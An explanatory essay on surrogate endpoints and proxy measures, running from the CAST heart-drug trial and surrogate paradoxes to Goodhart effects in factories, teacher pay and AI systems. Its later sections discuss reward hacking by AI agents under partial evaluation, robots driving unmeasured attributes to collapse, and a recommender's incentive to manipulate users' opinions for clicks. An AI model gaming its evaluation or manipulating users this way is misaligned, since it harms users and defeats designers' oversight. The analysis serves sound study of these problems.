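A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. The left ventricle may then contract before it has filled, which doctors call an extra or premature beat. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* gives the usual reason for treating such beats: they can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping properly. Extra beats were also a known risk factor for cardiac death, and doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress them. They assumed that the number of extra beats was a mediator and that lowering it with a drug would therefore save lives.

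Earlier studies had been too small to check this. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres in the United States and elsewhere. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that the patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and had at least six extra beats an hour and a left ventricle that pumped out no more than 55% of its blood with each beat. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the registry record, the trial had an unusual first stage. Doctors gave each patient a drug openly, then randomized only the patients whose heart rhythm improved.

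In April 1989 the organizers stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them had died. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported these deaths over an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
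| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths from irregular heart rhythms. Echt and colleagues did not know why. If the extra beats had only been a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would not have changed survival. The excess deaths mean that the drugs affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats did not capture.

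A smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, shows how easily researchers can miss such harm. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* recounts that 9 of 48 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. Among the patients who could still be examined in the sixth week, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent and noted that the study was not designed to measure survival. But the arrhythmia count left out patients who had died. If we count every death as a severe arrhythmia, the rates become 33% on lorcainide and 40% on placebo, and most of the apparent benefit disappears.

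### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. For this to work, the surrogate has to capture the whole relation between treatment and outcome:

P(G | M, A) = P(G | M)

The test requires that, among patients with the same surrogate value, knowing who took the drug does not help predict how they will fare. If fewer extra beats predicted longer survival, the heart drugs fail this test, because treated patients had fewer extra beats but died more often.

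The criterion looks like a check that all of the drug's effect passes through M. It works as such a check if the graph is just A → M → G. But the condition of a patient's heart muscle, U, probably affects both the number of extra beats and survival:

A → M → G
M ← U → G

Let A be 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for the others, and let a higher M mean fewer extra beats. Suppose that

M = A + U + noise
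G = M + 2U

where U and the noise are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The drug raises M by 1, which raises G by 1, and it has no other effect, so M is a perfect mediator. But among patients with the same M, the average of U is (M − A)/2, so the average of G is 2M − A. At any given M, treated patients do worse by 1, because they needed the drug to reach a level that the others reached with healthier hearts. Prentice's criterion therefore rejects a perfect mediator.

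The criterion can also accept a useless surrogate. If the second equation is changed to G = A + 2U, the drug helps directly and M has no effect on G. The average of G among patients with the same M is now A + (M − A) = M, which no longer depends on A, so the criterion holds. If a second drug also raises M by 1 but has no direct effect on G, the surrogate predicts that G will rise by 1, but G does not change. Researchers needed the surrogate for the second drug, since they already had outcomes for the first.

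*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* attributes the problem to these common causes. Comparing patients who happen to have the same M differs from setting M by experiment.

### How a good surrogate hides a harmful drug

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, coined the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate, improving the surrogate improves the outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, uses a slightly wider version, in which the surrogate and the outcome need only be positively correlated. He shows that the paradox requires at least one of the following:

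- The treatment also affects the outcome by another route, and this effect is harmful. The health ministry that moved its nurses had this problem.
- Something unmeasured affects both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, people with healthier hearts might have fewer extra beats and live longer, even if suppressing the beats were itself harmful.
- The treatment does not improve the surrogate for everyone whose outcome depends on it. VanderWeele calls this a lack of transitivity.

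Lack of transitivity is the least obvious of these. Suppose that every untreated patient has 10 extra beats an hour. A drug stops the beats in 90% of patients but brings on 60 an hour in the rest:

| Extra beats per hour | Risk of death | Share of untreated patients | Share of treated patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 0% | 90% |
| 10 | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 60 | 25% | 0% | 10% |

The drug reduces the average number of extra beats from 10 to 6, but the risk of death rises from 5% to 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 25% = 6.1%. This happens even though fewer beats always mean a lower risk, the drug acts only through the beats, and there is no hidden common cause. The drug also satisfies Prentice's equation, since a patient's risk depends only on the number of beats. A researcher who looked only at the average would approve the drug without noticing the patients with 60 extra beats, who are visible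 in the whole distribution.

This is probably not what happened in CAST. The doctors had already checked that the drugs suppressed each patient's extra beats, and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups. The results fit better with the drugs causing harm by another route.

### Comparing each patient with himself

Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, propose a way to deal with hidden common causes. Each patient has two potential surrogate values, one with the drug and one without. Patients who share the same pair of values form a principal stratum. If the surrogate is either good or bad, for example, one stratum contains the patients whose surrogate is good with or without the drug, and another contains those whose surrogate is good only with it. The drug cannot move patients between strata, so comparing treated and untreated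 patients within a stratum gives a causal effect. Frangakis and Rubin's first requirement for a surrogate is causal necessity, which *Informed decision‐making* explains as the condition that the drug may change the outcome only for patients whose surrogate it changes.

This requirement does not distinguish the perfect mediator that failed Prentice's test from the useless one. Both meet it, because it restricts only what may happen to patients whose surrogate stays the same, and in both examples the drug changes every patient's surrogate. The drug also changes every patient's surrogate in the example with 60 beats, so causal necessity does not prevent the paradox there either. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of principal surrogates in general.

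In practice, doctors also cannot tell which stratum a patient belongs to, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and they see only one of the two surrogate values. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, build on the idea of strata but replace the yes-or-no verdict with a surface that shows how well effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome. Estimating this surface still requires filling in the missing surrogate values.

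### Conditions that rule the paradox out

Chen and colleagues start from what a doctor wants to know, which is whether a drug that improves the surrogate will help or harm. They call a surrogate "consistent" if it avoids the paradox. In simplified form, a surrogate is consistent if it meets these conditions:

- The drug affects the outcome only through the surrogate.
- For patients with the same U, a better surrogate never makes the outcome worse.
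- For patients with the same U, the drug shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, so the share of patients above any given value never falls.

This works because, among patients whose hearts are in the same condition, the drug moves them towards better surrogate values, and better values do not hurt them, so on average the drug does not hurt them either. This is true for every condition of the heart, so it is true for all patients together. VanderWeele's results also hold if the drug affects the outcome by another route, provided that effect is not harmful.

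Nobody can check these conditions directly if U is unmeasured. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) therefore proposes conditions that involve only observed data. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a compact set of this kind, which it credits to Parast and colleagues. In a randomized trial, the paradox cannot occur if:

- patients with a better surrogate tend to have better outcomes, in both groups;
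- the drug shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards;
- among patients with the same surrogate value, the treated ones do at least as well as the others.

The proof starts with the average outcome of the treated patients and changes it in two steps. The first step replaces each treated patient's expected outcome with that of an untreated patient who has the same surrogate value. The average can't rise, because the treated patients did at least as well. The second step replaces the treated patients' surrogate values with the lower ones of the untreated group. Again the average can't rise, because lower values go with worse outcomes. The result is the average outcome of the untreated patients, so the drug does no harm on average.

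The drug that causes 60 beats an hour fails the condition on the distribution, and a drug that does harm by another route can fail the condition on patients with equal surrogates. But a drug that fails a condition isn't necessarily harmful. In the perfect mediator example, the drug helped patients, yet it fails the condition on equal surrogates because treated patients did worse by 1 than untreated patients with the same M.

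A short trial of a new drug can test only whether the distribution of the surrogate shifts upwards. Testing the other conditions requires the outcome data that the surrogate was supposed to replace. Researchers therefore have to assume that what they learned from earlier drugs applies to the new one, and CAST is a warning against assuming this too readily. Even a drug that meets the conditions on average may harm some patients. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) notes that Ma and colleagues have derived bounds on the number of patients for whom a good surrogate result could be misleading.

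### Combining several short-term outcomes

A single surrogate often misses some of a treatment's effects. As with the health ministry's two mediators, several surrogates together may cover more of the paths from the treatment to the goal. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed this idea for economics in *The surrogate index* (2019). Their method needs an experiment with short-term results and a separate set of records that contains both short-term and long-term results:

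1. Use the older records to predict the long-term outcome from several short-term outcomes and from what was known about each person beforehand. This prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions. The experiment must be properly randomized. Once we know the short-term outcomes and the background information, knowing the treatment must not help us predict the long-term outcome. This is Prentice's criterion again. The relation between short-term and long-term outcomes must also be the same in the older records and in the experiment.

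Suppose a newspaper tests reminder e-mails. In its old records, each extra day a subscriber reads the paper in the first month is associated with $5 more revenue over 18 months, and renewing after that month is associated with $40 more. The e-mails add two days of reading and raise the renewal rate by 5 percentage points, so the index predicts a gain of 2 × $5 + 0.05 × $40 = $12 per subscriber.

But keen readers both read more and stay longer. If each extra day of reading prompted by an e-mail adds only $1, the real gain is $4. If the e-mails also annoy some subscribers into cancelling after half a year, at an average cost of $6, the newspaper loses a net $2 per subscriber. Judging by the index, the newspaper would have sent the e-mails in every case.

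### How well the index has predicted

Athey and colleagues tested their index on a job-training programme in California. Using employment rates from the first year and a half, they estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the long-term data. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applied the method to discounts for subscribers of *The Boston Globe*. The researchers used the index to decide who should get which discount. These choices did about as well as choices based on actual revenue over 18 months, and better than those based on simple short-term measures.

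The errors are smaller because the index ignores variation in the long-term outcome that has nothing to do with the short-term ones. But the error bars are only right if the index is valid. If the newspaper's e-mails drive people away later, more data will narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

Online companies use these methods because they run many experiments and do not want to wait months for each result. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of their practice, describes the simplest version, called an "autosurrogate". An autosurrogate estimates the long-term effect on a metric from the short-term effect on the same metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor.

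The largest comparison used 200 experiments at Netflix, with more than a thousand variants of the service, to test whether an index based on the first 14 days would lead to the same conclusions as the effects measured after 63 days. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but this figure overstates the index's reliability because many variants make no detectable difference, and agreement on those is easy. Among variants that showed a significant benefit after 63 days, the index identified only 79% or 65%, depending on the analysis. The index was therefore a fairly safe guide but missed many improvements. The comparison also covered only nine weeks, so it provides little evidence about effects that take a year to appear.

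*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how a company can use its past experiments to deal with hidden common causes. The newspaper could look at earlier experiments that changed how much people read and measure how much revenue changed as a result, instead of comparing keen readers with casual ones. Each random assignment serves as an instrument, much as the published scoring rule did in the work of Harris and colleagues. In the example, this would give a weight of $1 per day of reading instead of $5.

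Most such experiments have small effects, so chance differences between groups can bring back the original bias. If one group happens to contain more keen readers, both its reading and its revenue will look higher. The method removes this bias by splitting the data so that the same chance differences do not enter both sides of the comparison. It still assumes that the past experiments affected revenue only through the short-term outcomes in the index. It would correct the weight on reading but would not detect the subscribers who cancel half a year later because the e-mails annoy them.

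## Nail factories, school tests and partial measures

The newspaper's index left out the subscribers who cancel half a year later. Many proxies have the same weakness because they cause or reflect only one part of the goal. In a well-known story, Soviet nail factories had to make as many nails as possible, so they made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

### The nail factory

*Constructing Goodhart* draws the factory as a causal graph. The goal, G, is the economic value of the nails, and the proxy, M, is their number:

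machines → number
mould → number and mould → size
number → value, size → value and strength → value

The factory can raise the nail count by adding machines or by using a smaller mould. Extra machines affect value only through the number of nails, so counting nails is a good way to decide how many machines to run. A smaller mould also makes each nail smaller, which the count does not measure. The count therefore blocks every path from machines to value, as a safe mediator must, but not every path from the mould to value.

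Even with the mould, a higher count does not always do harm. Suppose the factory has 1,000 grams of steel, and that lighter nails are worth less:

| Weight of a nail | Number of nails | Value of each | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 g | 100 | 6 cents | $6 |
| 5 g | 200 | 4 cents | $8 |
| 2 g | 500 | 1 cent | $5 |
| 1 g | 1,000 | 0 | $0 |

A perfectionist factory that makes 10-gram nails gains $2 by moving to 5-gram ones. If it keeps going, it loses everything.

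*Constructing Goodhart* argues that we should expect such harm in practice because managers of real factories have already made most of the changes that improve one indicator without hurting another. Everyone in a business usually agrees to such changes. The remaining changes are trade-offs, such as the one between the number and size of nails, over which the sales and quality departments argue. The factory is then at a Pareto-optimal point, where no indicator can improve without another getting worse. A factory that started with a random mould might not be at such a point. The mould is as likely to be too big as too small, and if it makes giant useless nails, shrinking it improves both the number and the size.

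For example, a factory that wastes a quarter of its steel and makes 150 nails of 5 grams each can make 50 more just by cutting the waste. After that, it can make more nails only by making them smaller. The argument shows that something the proxy omits will suffer, but not that total value will fall straight away. Whether it does depends on how good the earlier compromise between number and size was. If that compromise was already the best available, raising the count further lowers total value.

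### Paying teachers for test scores

A school test has a different place in the graph, because the score is an effect of what pupils know, whereas the number of nails is a cause of their value. But the test is also partial if it covers only basic skills. In the United States around 1990, opponents of paying teachers by test scores argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed a model in which this argument can be correct. In economics, a principal is someone who hires another person, the agent, to act on her behalf. Here the school is the principal and the teacher is the agent:

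1. The teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills, t₁, and into higher-order thinking, t₂. Her efforts cost her C(t₁, t₂) and bring the school a benefit B(t₁, t₂).
2. The school cannot see her efforts. It sees only a signal, the test score x = t₁ + noise. No signal reflects t₂.
3. The school pays her αx + β, where α is the bonus per point and β is a fixed salary.
4. She chooses the efforts that give her the highest expected pay after subtracting their cost. If she dislikes risk, she also counts it as a cost that her pay depends on luck.
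5. The school chooses the α that maximizes its benefit minus all her costs, given how she will respond. β only settles how the two of them share the gain.

If she puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring, and C₁₂ measures how much working on one task adds to the strain of the other. r measures how much the teacher dislikes risk, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the score.

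The important part is the subtraction in the numerator. Suppose that the school's benefit is t₁ + 2t₂ and the teacher's cost is

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + c·t₁t₂ − 3(t₁ + t₂)

The last term means that she enjoys some teaching for its own sake. Since t₂ earns no bonus, she sets it to 3 − c·t₁, so each extra unit of effort on basic skills takes c units away from higher-order thinking. That costs the school 2c. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus is therefore 1 − 2c:

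| c | How the tasks interact | Best bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | Each makes the other easier | 2 |
| 0 | Independent | 1 |
| 0.25 | They compete a little | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | They compete more | 0 |
| 0.75 | They compete strongly | −0.5 |

When c is 0.5 and there is no bonus, the teacher puts 2 units into each task, and the school's benefit is 6. With a bonus of 1, she puts 3.33 units into basic skills and 1.33 into higher-order thinking. The benefit is still 6, but she works harder. When c is 0.75, the school would ideally charge her for high scores. If she can lower the scores without any downside to herself, charging her doesn't work, and the best the school can do is pay a flat salary, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

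In Holmstrom and Milgrom's strongest result, a builder renovating a home can give attention to speed, which the homeowner can measure, or to care and courtesy, which she can't. How much the work burdens him depends only on the total attention he gives it, and up to some point he likes working. On a fixed wage, he works up to that point and doesn't mind how he divides his attention, so he does as the homeowner asks. If she offers even a tiny bonus for finishing early, he gives all his attention to speed. If a job done without care is worthless, the homeowner does best to offer no bonus, even to a builder who doesn't mind risk.

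This extreme response comes from the assumption that the builder is indifferent between the tasks. If he took some pride in careful work, a small bonus would not make him abandon it. The teacher example, where effort shifts gradually, is probably closer to how most people behave.

Instead of relying on weak incentives, the school could give the two tasks to different teachers and pay a bonus only to the one who teaches basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should generally put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. Employers can also encourage effort on a task without measuring it, by restricting competing activities.

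### Evidence from contracts

Holmstrom and Milgrom's only evidence about schools is an anecdote. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught after giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. This shows that teachers respond to such ratings, but it offers little support for the model, because she gamed one measure rather than moving honest effort from one subject to another. One case also can't establish how common either response is.

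Their evidence about firms is better. Makers of electronic components can employ their own salespeople or use independent representatives, and many do both. Anderson and Schmittlein found that the best predictor of an employed sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure each person's sales. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept what was left, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Under the model, the reason would be that a restaurant's long-term value is hard to measure. A franchisee owns that value and so has a reason to protect it, but a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it.

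These patterns fit the model, but the firms chose their own arrangements, so we can't infer from the comparisons how a bonus would affect the quality of a given manager's work. The patterns may also have other explanations. For home renovation, Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that owners often change the design midway, which would make a bonus for finishing on time hard to enforce.

### Distortion as an angle

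Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk. His index of distortion is the cosine of an angle. List the effects of each action on the goal as one vector, d, and its effects on the proxy as another, y. The cosine of the angle between them is

cos β = (d·y) / (|d|·|y|)

A cosine of 1 means the proxy rewards every action in proportion to its value. A cosine of 0 means the vectors are at right angles, so the proxy gives no useful direction.

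If G = a + b and M = a, then d is (1, 1), y is (1, 0), and the angle between them is 45 degrees, with a cosine of 0.71. If limited effort requires a² + b² = 1, an agent that maximizes M chooses a = 1 and b = 0, which gives G = 1. The best choice is a = b = 0.71, which gives G = 1.41. The agent achieves 71% of the best result, which equals the cosine.

In a comment under *Constructing Goodhart*, a reader suggested almost the same example, with a larger circle. The reply was that on the circle itself, it isn't clear why anyone would have thought a was a good proxy. But people may start inside the circle, where a can rise without b falling. Suppose that a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, so the goal is 0.8. Raising a to 0.8 while b stays the same lifts the goal to 1.4. That point lies on the circle, so a can rise further only if b falls. When a reaches 1, the goal has dropped to 1, which is still more than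 the 0.8 at the start.

Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, links the angle to the value of an incentive scheme. In his basic model, the agent chooses both how much to work and on what, and the cost of effort is half the sum of the squared efforts on each task. If the agent does not mind risk, the squared cosine of the angle is the share of the best possible surplus (benefit minus the cost of effort) that the principal can obtain. With G = a + b and M = a, that share is one half. If a goal has N equally valuable parts and the proxy covers K of them, the share is K/N, so a test of one of four equally valuable skills would deliver a quarter of the possible surplus.

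In Budde's model, a partial measure is better than none unless it is at right angles to the goal, which is a good reply to people who would abandon every partial measure. But the model assumes that an agent who gets no bonus does nothing, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher already works at both tasks. This difference explains much of the disagreement, because a partial measure can do little harm if people would otherwise do nothing, but real damage if they would otherwise balance their tasks. So a school would need to know how its teachers behave without a bonus before it could tell whether a bonus would help.

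Budde also shows that the angle between the measures can mislead when tasks interact, because it is only a rough guide to how closely the agent's actions match the best ones. Suppose that only a matters and the proxy is a + b. The squared cosine is again one half. But if work on either task makes the other easier, the agent should do some b anyway, and the proxy preserves three quarters of the surplus. A principal may even prefer this distorted proxy to a perfectly aligned one, as in Budde's example when the agent strongly dislikes risk. The distorted proxy responds so much more to effort that luck matters less.

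### When the goal falls without limit

In the circle example, an agent that ignores b still achieves 71% of the best result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when the loss has no limit. Their model has four parts:

- The world has L attributes, and a person would like more of each.
- The attributes compete for shared resources, so the person cannot have unlimited amounts of all of them.
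- A robot receives a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.
- The robot changes the world step by step and raises the proxy as far as resources allow.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were not, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to increase the proxy.

How bad this is depends on how much the omitted attributes matter when they are scarce. Suppose that the goal is ln a + ln b, the resource limit is a + b = 2, and the proxy is a:

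| a | b | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | −1.7 |
| 1.99 | 0.01 | −3.9 |
| 1.9999 | 0.0001 | −8.5 |

The last step raises the proxy by half a percent and lowers the goal by 4.6. As b approaches 0, the goal falls without limit, while the proxy never exceeds 2.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two conditions together guarantee this kind of collapse for every proxy that leaves something out. First, for any level u of the goal, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. (Formally, the possible states where the goal is at least u form a compact set for every u.) Second, an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The example meets both conditions. Since a cannot exceed 2, keeping the goal above u requires b to be at least e^u/2, and the robot eventually pushes b below that.

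The collapse depends on diminishing returns. If the goal were a + b instead, moving resources from b to a would never change it, even if b could fall without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in the goal from putting slightly more resources into it. When a is 1.99 and b is 0.01, the sensitivity of a is about 0.5 and that of b is 100, so the robot is taking resources from b, where they add about 200 times as much to the goal as they do in a.

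Many real attributes can't fall below some minimum. A teacher, for example, can't spend less than zero time on higher-order thinking. The minimum limits the loss, but it may be far below the starting level.

### Holding the rest fixed, or changing the proxy

One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute as it is. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in the goal. In the logarithm example, a robot that starts with a = 0.5 and b = 1 can safely raise a to 1. It must then stop, because the resources are used up and raising a further would require lowering b. Holding the omitted attributes fixed prevents harm but also rules out useful trade-offs. It is also hard to do, because the designer would have to protect attributes that she never listed.

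The designer can also check regularly and either change the proxy or switch the robot off. This can't help against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The only safe policy with such a robot is to switch it off at once.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also consider a robot that wastes nothing. For such a robot, a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes improves the goal as long as the changes are small. Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 1.5. The sensitivities are 2 and 0.67, so the designer should choose a as the proxy. Raising a to 1 lifts the goal from −0.3 to 0, and then she must stop the robot. Counting nails works the same way for the perfectionist factory, as long as someone stops it when the nails weigh 5 grams.

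The designer can combine the two remedies. At each check, the designer chooses a proxy containing only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed. Under standard assumptions about diminishing returns, this process converges to the best possible state.

The designer has to know how sensitive the goal currently is to attributes she may have left out because they were hard to measure. This is difficult, but ranking what matters most right now is much easier than writing down the whole goal. She also needs a robot that works slowly enough for her to react and does not interfere with her changes.

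### More tools than checks

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among N dimensions of quality, and its evaluators check only K of them. The designer gives dimension i a weight of wᵢ, and the evaluation gives each dimension it covers a weight of rᵢ. The evaluation signal drives a fraction λ of the agent's behaviour, and the designer's real aims drive the rest. The agent therefore acts as if the weights were

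λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for dimensions that the evaluation covers
(1 − λ)wᵢ for the others

Wang and Huang prove that, under any training method, the agent puts less effort than the designer would want into the dimensions that evaluation doesn't cover. The proof is sound, but much of the conclusion is already in the assumption that evaluation adds weight only to what it covers.

The loss can also be small. Suppose two dimensions are equally important, the evaluation covers one of them with the correct weight, λ is one half, and quality is the square root of effort. The agent then puts 80% of its effort into the covered dimension and 20% into the other, and total quality is only 5% below the best possible.

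Wang and Huang predict which dimensions will suffer by dividing the agent's weight on each dimension by the designer's. They call this ratio the distortion index. Developers can estimate it before releasing a system, taking the evaluation weights from the reward model's gradients and the designer's weights from experts or users.

They also claim that a covered dimension gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1, but this doesn't follow when the total amount of effort is fixed. If the evaluation weight in the example drops to 0.8, the covered dimension has an index of 0.9 but still gets 76% of the effort, because the other dimension's index is only 0.5. Developers should compare the indices with one another instead of with 1.

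Their other main result is about agents that use tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, since the agent can use it well or badly, and each interacting pair of tools adds at least one more. If all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer who runs five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and at most 10% with 100. As tools are added, coverage approaches zero unless the number of checks grows as fast as the number of pairs.

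The warning is reasonable, but a trivial interaction between two tools adds as much to the count as a dangerous one. A developer who checks only the most important 10% of interactions might lose little by skipping the rest.

Another objection is that a single score for the whole task might cover all the interactions at once. Wang and Huang answer that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so K is 1. I don't think this answers the objection, because the designer's own goal in their model is a single number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions, and a score equal to that sum would cause no distortion. In Baker's terms, its angle to the goal would be zero. The difficulty is getting the weights right, and producing more numbers doesn't necessarily help with that.

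We also can't use the model to determine whether partial evaluation is better than none. If the evaluation signal disappeared, the agent's remaining weights would be proportional to the designer's, so it would divide its effort perfectly. But Wang and Huang regard methods such as RLHF as ways to lower λ, and RLHF depends on partial evaluation. Without such evaluation, there might be no reason to expect the agent to care about the designer's aims at all.

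Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they suggest giving the same base model more and more tools and measuring how well it does on the dimensions that the evaluation leaves out. Their theory predicts that quality on those dimensions will fall as the number of tools grows.

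## Recommender systems and causal influence diagrams

An agent that maximizes a partial measure neglects whatever the measure leaves out. Sometimes it also has a reason to change what the measure leaves out, because doing so raises the score. For example, a website that recommends posts and counts clicks can get more clicks by finding posts that suit its users, or by changing its users so that they click more. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce a kind of causal graph that shows which variables an optimizer could gain from influencing. The designers in the example want the recommender to show posts that fit each user's interests, not to use polarizing posts to make people click more predictably.

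### Three kinds of node

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with extra types of node. A decision node stands for something the agent chooses, so it plays the role of the action, A. A utility node stands for what the agent maximizes, which is normally the proxy, M. The remaining variables are chance nodes. The recommender's diagram has these arrows:

original opinions → model of opinions → posts
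original opinions → later opinions
posts → later opinions → clicks
posts → clicks

The posts are the decision and the clicks are the utility. An arrow from a variable into a decision is an information link, which means the agent can observe that variable before it chooses. This recommender observes a model of the user's opinions but not the opinions themselves.

A structural causal influence model is a structural causal model for such a diagram, except that the decision has no equation. The agent supplies the missing equation by choosing a policy, which here picks posts given the model of opinions. Interventions then work as before. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

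### What the recommender gains

A comment under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (2021) gives an example with numbers. The recommender picks five posts and offers them one after another until the user stops clicking. He clicks on a link to a cat post with a probability of 50%. For a panda post the probability is only 40%, but once he has read one, he clicks on every further panda link. The expected numbers of clicks are:

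| Posts | Clicks | Clicks if his opinion of pandas could not change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A recommender that maximizes clicks will show pandas. The last column shows that it gains only because the first post changes his opinion.

An instrumental control incentive is an agent's incentive to influence a variable as a means to higher utility. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, define it as follows. The agent has such an incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there are an observation o that can occur and an alternative action a such that

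E[M_X(a) | o] ≠ E[M | o]

X(a) is the value X would have taken if the agent had chosen a. M_X(a) is the utility when X takes that value but the agent's actual choice has its usual effects along all paths that avoid X. In the example, let X be the user's later opinions and a be the cat posts. The optimal policy shows pandas and gets 2.00 clicks. If the user saw the same panda posts but held the opinions that the cat posts would have produced, the recommender would get 0.66 clicks. The incentive exists because these two values differ.

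The definition requires only a difference, which can be positive or negative. Suppose that sensational headlines get the most clicks overall, but lose some clicks by making the user trust the site less. The recommender then has an instrumental control incentive on trust, even though its best policy damages trust and would get more clicks if it didn't.

### What the graph can rule out

Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. In the recommender's graph, only the later opinions and the clicks lie on such a path.

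The test is sound, meaning that the incentive is impossible without such a path, whatever the equations are. The agent's choice cannot change X if no path leads from the decision to X, and changing X cannot change the utility if no path leads from X to the utility. In either case, the two sides of the formula are equal.

The test is also complete, which means only that for every graph with such a path, at least one set of equations produces the incentive. The proof constructs one in which the decision is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The agent then chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If X had the value that follows from choosing 0, the utility would be 0.

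Other equations for the same graph may produce no incentive. For example, suppose that reading about pandas raises the chance of clicking on the next panda link from 40% to only 45%. The recommender then does best by showing cats. If clicks on cat posts don't depend on the user's opinion of pandas, that opinion doesn't affect the optimal policy's utility. We can therefore use a graph to rule out an incentive, but not to prove that one exists. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues point out.

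The test works only if the arrows are causal. If the posts completely determine the later opinions, a graph without the arrow from opinions to clicks can fit the same data, because the arrow from posts to clicks can account for the whole effect. Applied to that graph, the test would wrongly rule out the incentive. Designers often know many of the arrows because they chose what the agent observes and maximizes, but they did not choose how posts affect people.

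A real recommender also makes many decisions. One way to apply the test is to fix a policy for the later decisions and examine the current one. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the models to recurring decisions, limits on what an agent may choose, and agents with imperfect memories. Its examples concern household saving rather than unwanted incentives.

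### Two related incentives

An agent would often gain from controlling variables that it cannot affect. A chess program would gain if its opponent resigned at once, but it may have no move that makes this happen. Such a variable has positive value of control, meaning the agent could get more utility if it could set the variable. The user's original opinions are another example, because the recommender would get more clicks from someone who had always loved pandas. To test whether a graph allows value of control, one removes the information links that cannot help the agent and looks for a directed path from the variable to a utility node.

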